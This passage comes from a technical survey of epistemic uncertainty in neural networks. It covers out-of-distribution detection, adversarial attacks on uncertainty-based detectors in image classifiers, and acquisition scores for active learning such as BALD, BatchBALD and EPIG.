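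A Gaussian process with a local kernel meets this condition. Its uncertainty starts at the same level everywhere, and each example reduces it only nearby. D'Angelo and Henning compare the reduction to a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump at each example. Epistemic uncertainty is then, very roughly, a constant minus p_id(x). Even this favourable case approximates the in-distribution density, not the likelihood ratio.

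Common network architectures do not imply a local kernel. As a network gets wider, its prior over functions approaches a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the activation function, and exact Bayesian inference becomes possible for regression. In *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) used this limit to separate the effect of the prior from errors in approximating the posterior. Even with exact inference, common architectures produced uncertainty that did not reflect where the training data lay. Finite networks with a carefully sampled posterior behaved similarly.

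In one test, D'Angelo and Henning placed the training data on two concentric rings. ReLU networks did not show high uncertainty in the centre or in the gap between the rings, although neither contained any data. For these networks, uncertainty before training varies with an input's length and direction, and the correlation between two inputs does not simply fall with distance. In a test with two clusters of points, networks with cosine activations behaved much more like the local kernel.

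However, a local kernel in pixel space did not help much with real images. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes to separate pairs of handwritten digits and tested them on images of clothing. The local kernel's AUROC was between 0.893 and 0.990, depending on its width, while the kernel of a wide ReLU network reached 0.995. Some clothing images were closer in pixel distance to the training digits than some test digits were. Even a kernel that tracks distance perfectly can fail to detect unfamiliar inputs if that distance does not match what people mean by "unfamiliar".

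Good prior knowledge can also conflict with OOD detection. If a function is known to repeat, a prior that allows only periodic functions lets the model predict confidently far outside the training range. In D'Angelo and Henning's example, such a prior roughly halved the average test error compared with a local kernel, although both errors varied considerably between runs. But the model's epistemic uncertainty no longer showed where the training data ended. The model's confidence is justified if the function does repeat, because it can then predict the outputs even for unfamiliar inputs.

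More recent experiments suggest a similar trade-off. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compares ordinary ensembles with ensembles of Bayesian networks. The Bayesian ensembles did better on OOD data but lost performance on familiar data, where large enough ordinary ensembles generally matched or beat them.

### Finding failures instead of unfamiliar inputs

The likelihood ratio is the best score only if the goal is to separate two sources of data. Yang and colleagues call OOD detection ill-defined because some researchers want to find new classes while others want to find inputs on which the model fails. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that safety monitors serve the second goal, and that researchers should judge them by how well they discard incorrect predictions.

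*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) includes uncertainty in the model and unsafe outputs among the things detection should find. One of its examples is a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the detector was designed for, but a European sign that the model failed to learn can be just as dangerous, even though it is within those conditions.

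The likelihood ratio can be a very poor way to find a classifier's failures. Suppose a classifier was trained without any photographs of fog but still recognises 97% of cats in light fog, while it gets only 60% of photographs right when they are familiar but ambiguous. A monitor that uses the likelihood ratio would send the foggy photographs to a person and let the ambiguous ones through.

When the goal is to detect the classifier's mistakes, the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives a different best score. The two groups to separate are now the inputs the classifier gets wrong and those it gets right. If e(x) is the probability that the classifier is wrong at x, the ratio of the two groups' densities is proportional to e(x)/(1 − e(x)). This ratio increases with e(x), so ranking inputs by it is the same as ranking them by e(x), which depends on both the labels and the classifier.

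Li and colleagues agree that many applications need a model to work despite a changed scanner or noise, as well as flag them. They also found that training for detection can make this harder. Outlier exposure, which trains a network to give every class the same probability on a collection of unrelated images, improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy on familiar classes under changed conditions by more than 10%.

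Changing the goal from detecting OOD inputs to catching errors answers only part of their criticism. If a classifier is uncertain about an ambiguous in-distribution photograph, flagging it is a false alarm under the first goal but may prevent an error under the second. If the classifier confidently labels an OOD photograph of a dog as a truck, the detector misses it under either goal. Catching errors also does not favour epistemic uncertainty in particular, because networks can agree that a photograph is ambiguous and still choose the wrong class.

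## Epistemic scores against adversarial inputs

Some of a classifier's mistakes happen because someone causes them on purpose, with adversarial examples. Papers on adversarial robustness make three separate claims about Bayesian neural networks and other models that report epistemic uncertainty:

- The model still predicts the right class for an altered input.
- The model may predict the wrong class, but its high uncertainty reveals that someone altered the input.
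- The uncertainty score stays reliable even when an attacker tries to change it.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A model could misclassify every altered image but flag them all, which would make it good at detecting attacks without making its predictions robust. A model could also label images correctly under attack but still let an attacker raise its uncertainty on normal images, which would flood a human reviewer with false alarms.

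### The off-manifold hypothesis

Most combinations of pixel values look like noise. Natural images fill only a thin region, called the data manifold, of the space of possible images. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) assumes that adversarial examples lie off this manifold because the alterations do not meaningfully change the picture. Networks that agree about natural images may then disagree about altered ones, which would raise the epistemic uncertainty.

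Feinman and colleagues measured uncertainty by the variance of 50 dropout predictions, which approximates mutual information. They compared altered images with their originals and counted how often the uncertainty rose:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 92% | 75% |
| Stronger attack, label only just changed | 99% | 83% |
| Stronger attack, label changed by a wide margin | 61% | 4% |

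Uncertainty usually rose when the altered image was just over the boundary between two classes. When the attack pushed CIFAR-10 images far past the boundary, uncertainty rose for only one image in 25, apparently because the dropout networks gave the same wrong answer.

A second score is based on how densely training images of the predicted class surround the input in feature space. It did better on these images, with the density falling for 99% of them. A detector that combined both scores reached an AUROC of 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on house numbers. Feinman and colleagues trained this detector on examples of the same kinds of attack they tested it on, so these figures don't measure how well it would detect a new kind.

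### An attacker who knows about the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers, including both scores from Feinman and colleagues. They considered an attacker who does not know that a detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows its type but not its parameters.

The dropout score detected 96% of the images altered by older attacks on MNIST, while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of normal ones. Carlini and Wagner then used a stronger attack that was not designed to evade the detector. The score still detected 75% of the altered images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

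Next they searched for images that would change the label while keeping the dropout networks in agreement. The detector caught 60% of the images from their first attempt. That attempt failed because of how they had set up the search, not because suitable images were rare. Their second attempt succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first, the defence would have looked much stronger than it was.

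The dropout score made attacks harder. On MNIST, the alterations had to be about 1.8 times as large as those needed against an unprotected network, which made them nearly visible to a person. On CIFAR-10, they had to be about five times as large but were still invisible. An attacker who did not know the network's parameters succeeded 90% of the time on MNIST, or 98% with alterations 15% larger. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten defences that was not completely broken.

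Their results also cast doubt on the off-manifold hypothesis. On CIFAR-10, 80% of their altered images had a higher feature density than the originals, so by this measure they were closer to the training data. Feinman and colleagues had found the opposite with other attacks, so whether an altered image leaves the manifold seems to depend on how the attacker made it.

On MNIST, a different detector did find a clear difference between natural and altered digits. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the image borders, which are almost always blank in MNIST but had been changed slightly by the attacks. An attacker could therefore avoid detection by leaving the borders unchanged. The same detector found no difference on CIFAR-10.

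### The case for mutual information

Smith and Gal kept the off-manifold hypothesis but argued that the choice of uncertainty measure matters. A handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7 has high total entropy, so a detector based on entropy would flag it even though nobody has tampered with it. Its mutual information should be low, because the networks agree that the digit is ambiguous.

They tested this by making images halfway between two MNIST digits of different classes. Averaging the pixels gives two faint digits on top of each other, which is unlike anything in the training data. For comparison, they also averaged the digits' compressed versions from an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them. Reconstructing an image from that average gives a plausible but ambiguous digit. Entropy was high for both kinds of image, but mutual information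 was clearly higher for the overlaid digits.

The autoencoder also let Smith and Gal map the dropout network's uncertainty, with each point corresponding to an image. Mutual information was low near the training digits, as it should be. But it was also low in some regions far from any training data, where the images were nonsense. The network confidently classified one of these images as a 2. Smith and Gal suggested that dropout explores only the neighbourhood of one good weight setting and misses others that would give different predictions. Combining several dropout networks trained from different starting weights raised the uncertainty in some of these regions.

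Mutual information has another weakness as a defence, because it can never exceed the total entropy. An ordinary attack tries to raise the probability of a wrong class. With two classes, if the average prediction gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99, the total entropy limits mutual information to 0.081 bits. At 0.999, the limit is 0.011 bits. An attacker who only wants a confident mistake can therefore push the score below a fixed threshold without knowing that the score is in use. This may have happened to the CIFAR-10 images that Feinman and colleagues' attack pushed far past the boundary.

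The limit applies to the value of mutual information, not to its rank. An altered image with a score of 0.01 bits would still stand out if normal images scored 0.001. Smith and Gal tested the ranking on photographs of cats and dogs, using a pretrained ResNet with dropout before a new last layer. The normal group contained both unaltered photographs and photographs with random noise. For the smaller of two alteration sizes, the AUROCs were:

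| Attack | Entropy, without dropout | Entropy, with dropout | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Momentum iterative method | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 |

Mutual information was the only score with an AUROC above 0.5, and Smith and Gal concluded that it was the only useful one. But entropy's AUROC of 0.05 means that altered photographs had lower entropy than normal ones in 95% of pairs. Flagging the most confident predictions instead of the least confident would have given an AUROC of 0.95 on the same data, far better than mutual information. An attacker could avoid that detector by altering photographs so that the model classifies them with ordinary confidence.

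Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019) built a new detector on the same hypothesis in *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*. For each input, they choose which units to switch off to minimize the uncertainty. They expect this to lower the uncertainty more for normal images than for altered ones, whose predictions are less stable. The detector would then raise fewer false alarms at a given threshold.

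### Why averaging might protect the prediction

Carbone and colleagues proposed in 2020 that Bayesian averaging could make the predictions themselves robust. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) proved this for an idealised case in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*.

Suppose a network's loss is zero everywhere on the data manifold. A small change to an input can then raise the loss only by moving the input off the manifold. The training data do not determine the slope of the network's output in directions that leave the manifold. For every infinitely wide network whose output rises in such a direction, there is another that fits the data equally well and whose output falls at the same rate. If the posterior gives both the same weight, their slopes cancel when averaged over the posterior.

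A simple classifier shows the effect. It has one informative feature x and 1,000 other features z_i that are zero in every training example. Its output is

2x + Σ_i w_i z_i

and it predicts the first class if the output is positive. The data reveal nothing about the weights w_i, so suppose each is equally likely to be 0.05 or −0.05. For an input with x = 1 and every z_i = 0, all networks give an output of 2.

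Now an attacker can change each z_i by up to 0.05. Against a single network, the attacker can lower the output by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5, which changes the class. In the exact Bayesian average the weights w_i cancel, so changing these features has no effect. Averages of a finite number of networks fall in between:

| Networks averaged | How far the attacker can lower the output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 |
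| 5 | about 0.94 |
| 100 | about 0.20 |
| Exact Bayesian average | 0 |

The example also shows that an input can leave the manifold without making the networks disagree much. If the attacker alters an input to fool one network, the outputs of the others typically change by only about 0.08. The averaged prediction is right, but the epistemic score barely rises, so the model would resist the attack without detecting it.

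The proof by Bortolussi and colleagues requires an infinitely wide network, the exact posterior and data that lie on a flat surface. It covers only attacks that follow the slope of the average loss. Even a nearly flat average loss does not always stop such an attack, because the fast gradient sign method uses only the direction of the slope, not its size.

Their experiments with finite networks nevertheless seemed encouraging. On MNIST, with brightness changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a strong attack failed on 86% of images for a network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. It failed on 51% for a network trained with variational inference and 33% for an ordinary network. On unaltered digits, the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network was less accurate than the ordinary one, at 91% versus 98%.

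### Errors behind the positive results

*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) checked the code behind four papers that had reported robustness in Bayesian networks, including those by Smith and Gal, Carbone and colleagues, and Bortolussi and colleagues. The code for all four applied the softmax twice. With two classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.73. Attacks based on these distorted probabilities are weaker, so the model seems more robust.

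Carbone, Bortolussi and their colleagues had reported that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reached 97% accuracy on MNIST under a strong attack. After Feng and colleagues corrected the code, accuracy was 2.2%. For variational inference, it fell from 93.8% to 0.07%. Besides the double softmax, numerical errors had set the slope of the loss to exactly zero for many images, so the attack had no gradient to use. This mistake would have been easy to miss because the theory predicts a vanishing slope.

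Feng and colleagues dispute only the claim that experiments with finite networks confirm the theory. The 86% figure comes from a later version of the paper by Bortolussi and colleagues and is for changes of 0.1 instead of 0.3. Feng and colleagues found no significant advantage over ordinary networks for smaller changes either, but they used a different architecture, so the two papers still disagree about small changes.

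The code for Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs experiment had two more errors. First, some layers of the network adjusted to each batch of test images, and the code processed normal, noisy and altered images in separate batches, so the detector may have picked up on differences between the batches. Second, the code clipped the noisy photographs' pixel values, which were on a scale of 0 to 255, to the range from 0 to 1. The clipped photographs looked nearly identical to one another and had very low epistemic uncertainty, which made them easy to tell apart from altered ones.

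The damaged photographs could have raised the AUROC a lot. If they made up half of the normal group and every altered photograph scored higher than every damaged one, an overall AUROC of 0.73 would correspond to only 0.46 against the undamaged normal photographs, which is worse than chance. When Feng and colleagues reran the experiment with corrected code, detection was no better than random, and mutual information had no advantage over total entropy.

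### Three tests of four Bayesian methods

Feng and colleagues also ran their own tests on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Monte Carlo dropout and two kinds of variational inference, one that approximates the posterior over weights and one that works with the functions the weights produce. They used a small four-layer network and a ResNet-18. The attacker knew everything about the model and could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

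The first test measured accuracy, and the Bayesian methods gave it no meaningful protection. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 0.6% on MNIST and from 92.3% to 6.7% on Fashion-MNIST. The accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design fell to 1.1% and 8.0%. On CIFAR-10, every Bayesian method fell to about 4% or 5%, as did an ordinary ResNet-18.

The second test measured detection on a set of images, half of them normal and half altered. Feng and colleagues had the model reject a growing share of the images, starting with the most uncertain, and averaged its accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates.

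If the model gets every normal image right and every altered one wrong, refusing at random gives an average accuracy of 50%. A perfect detector refuses the altered images first. After it has refused a share r of all images, with r below one half, its accuracy on the rest is ½/(1 − r), and after that it is 1. The average is

½ ln 2 + ½ = 84.7%

A detector that refuses all the normal images first gets ½ − ½ ln 2 = 15.3%. Feng and colleagues wrongly assume that accuracy changes linearly, so they give the limits as 87.5% and 12.5%.

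The third test used the same measure for OOD detection. Half of the images were familiar and half came from another dataset, such as house numbers for a network trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker altered only the OOD images, to make their uncertainty low. The results, in percent, were:

| Training data | Method | Altered images, attack on label | Altered images, attack on label and uncertainty | OOD images, no attack | OOD images, attack on uncertainty |
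|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 63.2 | 60.2 | 83.9 | 47.2 |
| | Dropout | 24.6 | 27.3 | 83.9 | 20.0 |
| | Variational, weights | 35.3 | 20.3 | 83.9 | 18.0 |
| | Variational, functions | 38.8 | 17.5 | 84.1 | 15.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 47.7 | 41.3 | 77.6 | 45.1 |
| | Dropout | 31.9 | 28.9 | 77.1 | 21.4 |
| | Variational, weights | 30.7 | 24.9 | 75.3 | 16.8 |
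| | Variational, functions | 30.9 | 24.2 | 76.8 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 22.9 | 19.7 | 77.5 | 15.3 |
| | Variational, weights | 19.8 | 19.9 | 79.2 | 15.3 |
| | Variational, functions | 20.8 | 20.1 | 80.5 | 15.2 |

In most cases, an attack that aimed only to change the label made detection much worse than random. The models were more certain about the altered images than about the normal ones, as one would expect if strong attacks produce confident mistakes. Every model scored at least 62% against the weaker fast gradient sign method, so testing with only this attack could have suggested that the detectors worked.

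The OOD results on CIFAR-10 are close to the worst possible. At 15.3%, the model rejected nearly every in-distribution photograph before any of the altered house numbers. Feng and colleagues say they are the first to show this kind of failure in Bayesian networks, though Everett and colleagues had already weakened OOD detection in dropout ensembles with a similar attack.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was a partial exception. It detected altered images better than chance on MNIST, even when the attack also targeted uncertainty, but did worse than chance on Fashion-MNIST. Feng and colleagues could run it only on networks with about 100,000 parameters, so they leave open whether larger networks with such an accurate posterior would do better.

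These detection tests used total entropy, so they are only indirect evidence about epistemic scores. If an attack drives total entropy close to zero, mutual information must also be close to zero, but it could still rank the altered images above the normal ones. The corrected cats-and-dogs experiment compared the two scores directly, and mutual information did not help.

Feng and colleagues argue that claims of detection deserve as much scrutiny as claims of robust prediction. They cite a 2022 proof by Florian Tramèr that a good enough detector can be converted into a robust classifier, though the conversion takes too much computation to be practical. They say that after almost a decade of research, only adversarial training, which trains the model on altered examples, had produced predictions robust to alterations of the usual size.

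### Changing the score without changing the label

An attacker may want to change a model's uncertainty without changing its predicted class. Feng and colleagues summarise a 2021 attack by Galil and El-Yaniv that raises the model's uncertainty on images it classifies correctly and lowers it on images it gets wrong.

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and passes the 100 with the highest uncertainty scores to a person. If the score ranks every mistake above every correct answer, the person receives all 100 mistakes and corrects them. If the attack reverses the ranking, the person receives 100 correct answers and all the mistakes go through. The model's own accuracy is 90% in both cases, so a team that monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack. The attack requires knowing the right labels, which an attacker may not have.

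Evidential networks are vulnerable too. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) tested models that output a Dirichlet distribution. They found that with standard training, the uncertainty estimates were not robust when used to identify correct predictions or detect adversarial examples. They also designed attacks that make a model confident about OOD inputs or uncertain about familiar ones.

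The form of the Dirichlet distribution suggests why this is possible. The prediction depends only on the proportions of the pseudo-counts, so an altered input that increases them all by the same factor would lower the epistemic score without changing the prediction.

Feng and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Zeng and colleagues that also broke OOD detection for deep ensembles and Gaussian processes. An attacker can use epistemic uncertainty to choose what to alter. In *Localized Uncertainty Attacks* (2021), Dia, Karaletsos and colleagues altered only the parts of an image where the classifier was uncertain. Against an undefended Bayesian classifier on CIFAR-10, this reduced the share of altered values from 99% to 63%, and accuracy still fell to nearly zero.

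One possible defence is to include attacks on uncertainty in training. Kopetzki and colleagues tried training Dirichlet models on inputs altered to change the label, inputs altered to change the uncertainty, and inputs with random noise. The training method used by Everett and colleagues also made ensembles harder to manipulate, but reduced their accuracy somewhat.

Feng and colleagues object that existing adversarial training methods for Bayesian networks replace the training data with altered data, so the result no longer approximates the original posterior. Studies of these methods have also measured accuracy under attack without checking whether the uncertainty estimates remain reliable.

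### Inputs chosen in response to the score

A standard OOD benchmark uses a fixed set of unfamiliar images that researchers collected without looking at the detector's scores. An adversarial benchmark's set is also fixed, but a real attacker can search for other images.

For a normal input x, let A(x) be the set of altered versions that an attacker could use and that the model gets wrong. A detector with score s and threshold t can stop every attack on x only if

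min s(x′) > t, taking the minimum over all x′ in A(x)

A benchmark tests only the few members of A(x) that one attack found. The condition fails if the detector misses any of them, and may fail even if it catches them all, because the attack may not have found the lowest-scoring member. The detection rate against a fixed attack is therefore an upper limit on the rate against an attacker who has the same freedom to alter inputs and can search for the lowest score. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST, the dropout score caught 75% of altered digits when the attacker ignored the score, but only about 2% when the attacker took it into account.

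## Choosing which examples to label

A detector for out-of-distribution or adversarial inputs applies its score after training. In active learning, the score determines which examples people label and therefore what the model learns from. Researchers call it the acquisition score.

### The loop and how researchers measure it

Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, were among the first to run this loop with deep networks. On MNIST, they began with 20 labelled digits and a pool of tens of thousands of unlabelled ones. They trained a small dropout network, scored every image in the pool, labelled the ten with the highest scores and trained again. They did this 100 times, testing the network on 10,000 other digits after each round. MNIST already has labels, so labelling an image meant revealing its label to the network.

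The result is a curve of test accuracy against the number of labels. Researchers often summarise it by the number of labels needed to reach a chosen error rate, or by the average accuracy over all rounds. Either summary can hide a change in which method is ahead. *A Unified Approach Towards Active Learning and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Schmidt, Schenk and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on CIFAR-100 in which methods that pick varied images led in the early rounds and a different method overtook them later. A team that can label only a few examples should therefore look at the start of the curve.

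The natural baseline is to label examples at random. This is hard to beat when the pool comes from the same distribution as the test inputs, because a random sample then contains each kind of input in roughly the same proportion as the test inputs do. It also rarely contains many copies of the same example.

### Learning about the weights or predicting better

We can choose which examples to label in order to learn about the model's weights or to improve the predictions we care about. These aims lead to different acquisition scores.

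Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD, follows the first aim. Let H[p(w | D)] be the entropy of the posterior over the weights, given the labelled data D. Labelling x and getting the answer y would change it to H[p(w | D, x, y)]. We don't know y yet, so we average over the model's own predictions for it:

BALD(x) = H[p(w | D)] − E_y H[p(w | D, x, y)]

Computing this quantity directly would require a new posterior over all the weights for every possible label of every candidate. But it equals the mutual information from the entropy decomposition, which requires only the predictions the networks have already made. David MacKay proposed the score in 1992, and Houlsby and colleagues popularised it as BALD in 2011.

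Expected error reduction follows the second aim. Let R(D) be the average loss on test inputs of a model trained on D. The score of a candidate is

R(D) − E_y R(D with (x, y) added)

Roy and McCallum proposed expected error reduction in 2001. It scores an input x by how much a label at x is expected to lower the test loss, so no other score can do better at lowering that loss when the budget is a single label. Paplhám and colleagues point out that retraining doesn't change the loss of the best possible predictor, so the score is also the expected fall in regret, averaged over the test inputs. An epistemic score instead estimates the current model's regret at x.

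A regression with two weights shows how far apart the two aims can be. Let

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + noise

where each weight has a prior variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 1. Every test input is at (1, 0), so only w₁ affects the predictions that matter. The inverse of the weights' covariance matrix starts as the identity matrix, and a label at x adds xxᵀ to it. Its determinant grows from 1 to 1 + x₁² + x₂². The entropy of a Gaussian falls by half the logarithm of that factor, so

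BALD(x) = ½ ln(1 + x₁² + x₂²)

Here are the scores of three candidates, and the epistemic variance that would remain at the test inputs after labelling each one:

| Candidate | BALD | Variance at the test inputs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.35 nats | 0.5 |
| (0, 3) | 1.15 nats | 1 |
| (3, 0) | 1.15 nats | 0.1 |

The variance at the test inputs is 1 before labelling. If the pool contains only (1, 0) and (0, 3), BALD selects (0, 3), which gives a lot of information about w₂ but leaves the variance at the test inputs unchanged. Expected error reduction selects (1, 0), which halves that variance. If (3, 0) is also available, it is by far the best choice, but BALD scores it the same as (0, 3).

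In this small model, BALD wastes only one label, because after a label at (0, 3), a second one there would give 0.32 nats, slightly less than the 0.35 nats from (1, 0). The waste grows when inputs can be odd in many different ways. Suppose a pool has 900 inputs identical to the test inputs and 100 oddities, each with a value of 3 in its own feature and 0 in all the others. Each of these features has its own weight. BALD selects all 100 oddities first, and the variance at the test inputs stays at 1. Labelling 100 random inputs instead would include about 90 useful ones and reduce that variance to about 0.01. In a pool ten times as large with the same share of oddities, BALD would waste the first 1,000 labels.

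*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in a simulated problem with two features and two classes, using a Gaussian-process classifier, a budget of 50 labels and 100 repeated runs. With a pool of 100,000 inputs, BALD did far worse than random selection because it kept choosing points at the extremes. Its accuracy fell as the pool grew, since a larger pool contains more extreme points. The distribution of the pool never changed, so the failure did not require a mismatch between training and test data.

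They also prove that the waste has no limit. Suppose we use a Gaussian process with a local kernel and want predictions between 0 and 1, but place M labels at M, 2M, and so on up to M². In their example, each label adds about 0.35 nats because the points are too far apart to give information about one another. As M grows, the total information goes to infinity, while the information about the predictions we want goes to zero.

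Expected error reduction is optimal for choosing one label, but repeatedly choosing the best single label need not give the best set. Suppose the test inputs are still at (1, 0) and the pool contains only (0.5, 0), (1, 10) and (0, 10). The best single label is (0.5, 0), which reduces the variance to 0.80, and adding the best remaining label reduces it to 0.79. Labelling (1, 10) and (0, 10) instead reduces it to 0.67. Neither of these labels reduces the variance much alone, but the label at (0, 10) lets us estimate w₂ well enough to subtract its effect from the label at (1, 10).

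It also takes a lot of computation with neural networks. For a pool of 50,000 images in ten classes, choosing a single image to label would mean training 500,000 networks, one for each combination of image and possible label. The true label probabilities are unknown, so practical versions use the model's own predictions instead.

### Scores aimed at predictions

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose a cheaper score for the second aim, the expected predictive information gain (EPIG). It is the mutual information between the candidate's label y and the label y* of a test input x*, averaged over test inputs:

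EPIG(x) = E_x* I(y; y* | x, x*)

In the two-weight example, EPIG is 0.14 nats for (1, 0), 0 for (0, 3) and 0.30 for (3, 0), so it ranks the three candidates correctly.

EPIG needs no retraining because an ensemble already contains beliefs about how labels go together. For M networks, the joint probability of the two labels is

p(y, y* | x, x*) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(y | x) p_m(y* | x*)

Suppose two networks give a candidate photograph probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 of belonging to the first class. BALD is then 0.53 bits. If the networks also predict 0.9 and 0.1 for a test photograph, the candidate's label would help show which network to trust there, and would provide 0.32 bits of information about the test label. If the networks make the same prediction for the test photograph, the candidate's label provides no information about the test label, however strongly they disagree about the candidate.

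For classification, Bickford Smith and colleagues show that choosing the candidate with the highest EPIG is the same as minimising the expected log loss on the test inputs after the new label, with the expectation computed from the model's own predictions. EPIG is therefore a form of expected error reduction. Like BALD, it depends on the ensemble, so if the networks wrongly agreed about the test inputs, every candidate would score near zero.

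A team needs examples of the inputs the model will face to compute EPIG, but not their labels. A hospital could therefore use scans that privacy rules prevent it from sending to annotators, and label other scans that are informative about them. If no such examples exist, the team can sample from the pool. The extra computation grows with the number of example inputs used.

According to *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021), an earlier paper on EPIG, MacKay introduced the score in 1992 under the name "mean marginal information gain". *Causal-EPIG* (2025) adapts it to estimating how much a treatment changes the outcome for different people, where each candidate is a person paired with a treatment.

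Pretrained models can make this kind of score easier to compute. A tabular foundation model is a network, pretrained on many tables, that takes labelled rows and a new row as input and predicts the new row's label without further training. *When, Where, How* (2026) defines EPIG for such models with their weights frozen. Adding a candidate row to the input with each of its possible labels in turn shows how the prediction for a test row would change. Each hypothetical update takes one more pass through the network instead of a training run, which removes much of the obstacle to expected error reduction, and the calculation needs no ensemble. The score is zero exactly when no possible label for the candidate would change the prediction for any test row.

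### Choosing several examples at once

Retraining after every label is slow and keeps the labeler waiting, so most teams label a batch in each round. The simplest way to choose a batch is to take the examples with the highest individual scores, as Gal and colleagues did, but these may be nearly identical. If one blurred 7 has the highest score in the pool, ten similar 7s will probably score almost as high, and after the first is labeled, labeling the others adds little information.

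*BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) scores a batch by the mutual information between all its labels together and the weights. In the two-weight regression, suppose the pool contains two copies of (0, 3) and one of (1, 0), and we want two labels. Ordinary BALD adds up the individual scores, which gives 2.30 nats for the two copies and 1.50 for (0, 3) with (1, 0), so it selects the copies. Their joint information is only 1.47 nats, because the second copy mostly repeats the information in the first. The mixed pair has no overlap, so its joint score is also 1.50 nats, and BatchBALD selects it.

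There are far too many possible batches to check them all, so the algorithm builds one by repeatedly adding the example that most increases the joint information. That increase can only shrink as the batch grows, and Kirsch and colleagues use this to prove that the final batch has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information in the best possible batch.

The joint score still takes a lot of computation. Ten images in ten classes have ten billion possible combinations of labels. Kirsch and colleagues sum over every combination for about the first four images in a batch, then switch to a random sample of 10,000 combinations. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) offers an approximation that takes less computation for large batches.

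To test how the methods handle redundant examples, Kirsch and colleagues put three copies of each image into the MNIST pool, with a little noise added so they were not identical. With batches of ten, BALD did worse than random selection, and adding more copies made it worse still. BatchBALD did not have this problem. On ordinary MNIST, BALD's accuracy for a given number of labels also dropped substantially as the batch size rose from 1 to 40, while BatchBALD's dropped only slightly.

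Redundancy may be serious enough that a less precise score picks a better batch. Joint scoring requires each dropout network to keep the same units switched off for every image. For ordinary BALD, Kirsch and colleagues let the switched-off units vary from image to image, because the extra noise usually improved its results. The noise probably helped by breaking up groups of similar images that would otherwise all score highly.

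BatchBALD avoids repetition within a batch but doesn't select for relevance. In the pool with 100 oddities, each one gives information about a different weight, so the information from a batch of ten doesn't overlap. BatchBALD would therefore fill its first ten batches with oddities, as BALD would.

### How many labels the scores save

Gal and colleagues compared four acquisition scores with random selection on MNIST. The table gives the number of images acquired before the network reached a test error of 10% or 5%, averaged over three runs:

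| Acquisition score | 10% error | 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Variation ratio (one minus the highest average probability) | 120 | 295 |
| BALD | 145 | 335 |
| Total entropy | 165 | 355 |
| Standard deviation of the class probabilities, averaged over classes | 230 | 695 |
| Random selection | 255 | 835 |

BALD needed 60% fewer labels than random selection to reach 5% error. All the methods also used 100 labelled images to tune the training, and BALD needed about 53% fewer labels if those are included.

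However, the experiment does not show that a score has to be epistemic to work well. The variation ratio and the total entropy both measure total uncertainty, and they did about as well as BALD. The average standard deviation measures only disagreement between the dropout predictions, yet it did little better than random selection. Total uncertainty may work well on MNIST because few digits are ambiguous, so most of a network's uncertainty comes from lack of data. Entropy would be a much riskier choice in a pool full of images that nobody can classify.

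The number of labels needed also depends heavily on the implementation. Kirsch and colleagues ran BALD again on MNIST, with the same batch size of ten, and reached 5% error with a median of 250 labels over six runs. They attribute the improvement over the earlier 335 to differences in the network, its settings and the way they retrained it. BatchBALD needed 200 labels. The two BALD results therefore differ by 85 labels, more than the 50 that separate BALD from BatchBALD in Kirsch and colleagues' own runs. A comparison of acquisition scores means little unless they are all run with the same network and training procedure.

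Kirsch and colleagues found that BALD lost its advantage over random selection on EMNIST, a dataset with 47 classes of digits and letters, even with batches of only five examples. It selected too few examples from some classes. BatchBALD chose more evenly across classes and beat both methods.

Another experiment used a network pretrained on ImageNet and a pool of 160,000 photographs from CINIC-10, a dataset that combines CIFAR-10 with reduced ImageNet images. BatchBALD reached 59% accuracy with 1,170 labels, 12% fewer than the 1,330 BALD needed.

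EPIG has done well against both BALD and random selection. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested it on telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings, using random forests and dropout networks, with 300 labels and 20 runs each. EPIG clearly beat BALD in some tests and matched it in the rest.

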